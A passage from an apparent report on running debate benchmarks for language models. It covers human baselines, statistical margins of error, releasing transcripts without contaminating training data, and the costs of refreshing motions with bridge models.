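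An operator who can afford it should therefore collect some human verdicts on each new version. If five people judge each of 100 debates, the operator can compare the model judge with the human majority. Agreement on 80 of the 100 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which is small enough to detect a bad judge but too large to choose between two good ones.

### Losing the human baseline

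Some suites also report how models compare with people. Replacing the motions breaks this comparison, because people haven't debated the new ones.

*This House Debates AI* shows how much work such a baseline takes. Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 experienced human debaters in a total of 100 six-turn debates, and each debate received five ratings, for 500 in all. The model ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average performance score.

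Even this much work gives an imprecise baseline. With 100 debates, the margin of error on the model's win rate is about ten percentage points, or roughly 70 rating points. The ranking of individual people is even less certain, since each of the 20 people averages only five debates.

A later model could debate Llama 3.1 405B on the same motions, which would allow an indirect comparison with these people. Llama's weights are open, so this comparison will remain possible. But five human raters decided the original debates, so a model judge would first have to judge those transcripts too. The newer model could also beat Llama in ways that wouldn't work against a person.

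The connection is weaker on new motions because we would have to assume that people do as well against Llama on these as they did on the old ones. But people may know much more than a model from 2024 about a recent local dispute, or much less about a technical subject.

A new human baseline needs new human debates. At $50 per human debater and $7 per rating, another 100 debates, each with one human debater and five raters, would cost $8,500. Few operators could pay that at every update, so the motions with human results belong in the frozen part of a split suite. Operators should label any human comparison for the rolling part as an estimate.

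### Publishing transcripts without training later models on them

Outsiders can check a judge's verdicts only if they can read the debates, but every published transcript may add to later models' exposure. Cao and Zhao's planned release alone contains more than 11,000 rounds of argument.

Ratings don't require transcripts, so the tension is smaller than it looks. An operator can publish all the verdicts immediately, and anyone can then recalculate the ratings or add new results to them. Only readers who want to judge the debates again need the transcripts.

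In a rolling suite, the operator can publish a motion's transcripts when it retires the motion. If it retires 30 of 120 motions each year, readers can regularly check the judge on complete sets of debates. Later models may still learn the suite's general style from the released text, but they won't get prepared arguments for the motions still in use.

A frozen suite has no such moment. For private motions, the operator can give a confidential sample to an independent auditor. If 5% of the debates have some fault, such as a default verdict or an incomplete speech, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty debate. The operator should first publish a hash of the full archive and then let the auditor choose the sample, which makes it harder to hide bad debates.

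Some operators may prefer to publish everything with a distinctive marker so that developers can leave the text out of training. This helps only if developers look for the marker and people who copy the debates don't remove it. Delaying the release is safer for motions that the operator still needs.

### What a refresh costs

In a full round robin, every model debates every other model on each new motion, with a side swap. For N models and K motions, the number of debates is

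N(N − 1)K

Twelve models and 30 new motions therefore need 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 debates. The operator can reduce this by choosing B of the models as bridges. The bridges debate one another and all the other models, but the others don't debate among themselves:

B(2N − B − 1)K

With three bridges, this comes to 3 × 20 × 30 = 1,800 debates, a saving of 55%.

The saving makes the results less precise. If the models are about equally strong and the debates are independent, the standard error of the gap between two models that aren't bridges rises from 18 rating points to 37. Spreading the same 1,800 debates evenly over all 66 pairs would keep it to about 27. Bridges are therefore a poor way to rank twelve models that are all available at once. They become useful when a model is retired or a new one is added. Adding a thirteenth model takes 180 debates against three bridges, compared with 720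 against all twelve models.

The price of a debate depends mostly on how much text the models generate. Suppose each debater gives three speeches of 400 tokens and uses another 1,600 tokens of reasoning before each one, and the judge uses 2,000 tokens to reach a verdict. The debate then takes about 14,000 output tokens and 10,700 input tokens, including the instructions and earlier speeches that the models reread each turn.

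Releasebot lists Gemini 4 Carbon at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, including reasoning tokens. If every participant cost the same, one debate would cost about 32 cents, the full round robin roughly $1,280, and the version with bridges roughly $580. A new verdict on a stored transcript would cost about 5 cents.

Writing motions costs more. If drafting and checking one motion takes four hours at $50 an hour, 30 motions cost $6,000.

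The next table compares a year under each policy for a suite of 120 motions and 12 models, three of which are bridges. Each new motion gets a 20-debate pilot. Except in the one-off editions, four new models debate the bridges on 120 motions during the year. The existing models debate any new motions through the bridges.

| Policy | New motions | Debates | Model fees | Writing | What the operator loses |
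|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public frozen suite | 0 | 2,880 | $930 | $0 | Protection from exposure |
| Partial replacement, 30 a year | 30 | 5,280 | $1,700 | $6,000 | Human baselines and part of the link to older versions |
| Growing bank, 30 added a year | 30 | 5,280 | $1,700 | $6,000 | A common test for all models |
| New set for one yearly edition | 120 | 9,600 | $3,100 | $24,000 | All shared motions between editions |
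| 40 private frozen and 80 rolling, 20 replaced a year | 20 | 4,480 | $1,450 | $4,000 | Precision in each part, and open access to the frozen part |

The yearly edition's 12 entrants are assumed to include the newcomers and three that act as bridges. A full round robin would raise the edition's total from 9,600 debates to 18,240. The split suite also needed 40 private motions at the start, and writing them would cost another $8,000 at the same rate.

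These figures leave out new human baselines, hardware for open-weight models and the operator's time. They also depend on how much the models reason. If the models generated ten times as many tokens, a debate would cost about $2.84, and the model fees for partial replacement would rise to around $15,000, more than twice the cost of writing the motions. Costs can also rise when a provider forces a change of model. According to Releasebot, requests for Gemini 4 Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December 2026. The two have the same rates, but Carbon can use more reasoning tokens on complex tasks.

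An operator who needs to save money should usually cut back on writing motions before cutting bridge runs. At 32 cents a debate, having a departing model debate three bridges on 30 reserve motions costs about $58, and these debates can't be run after the model retires.
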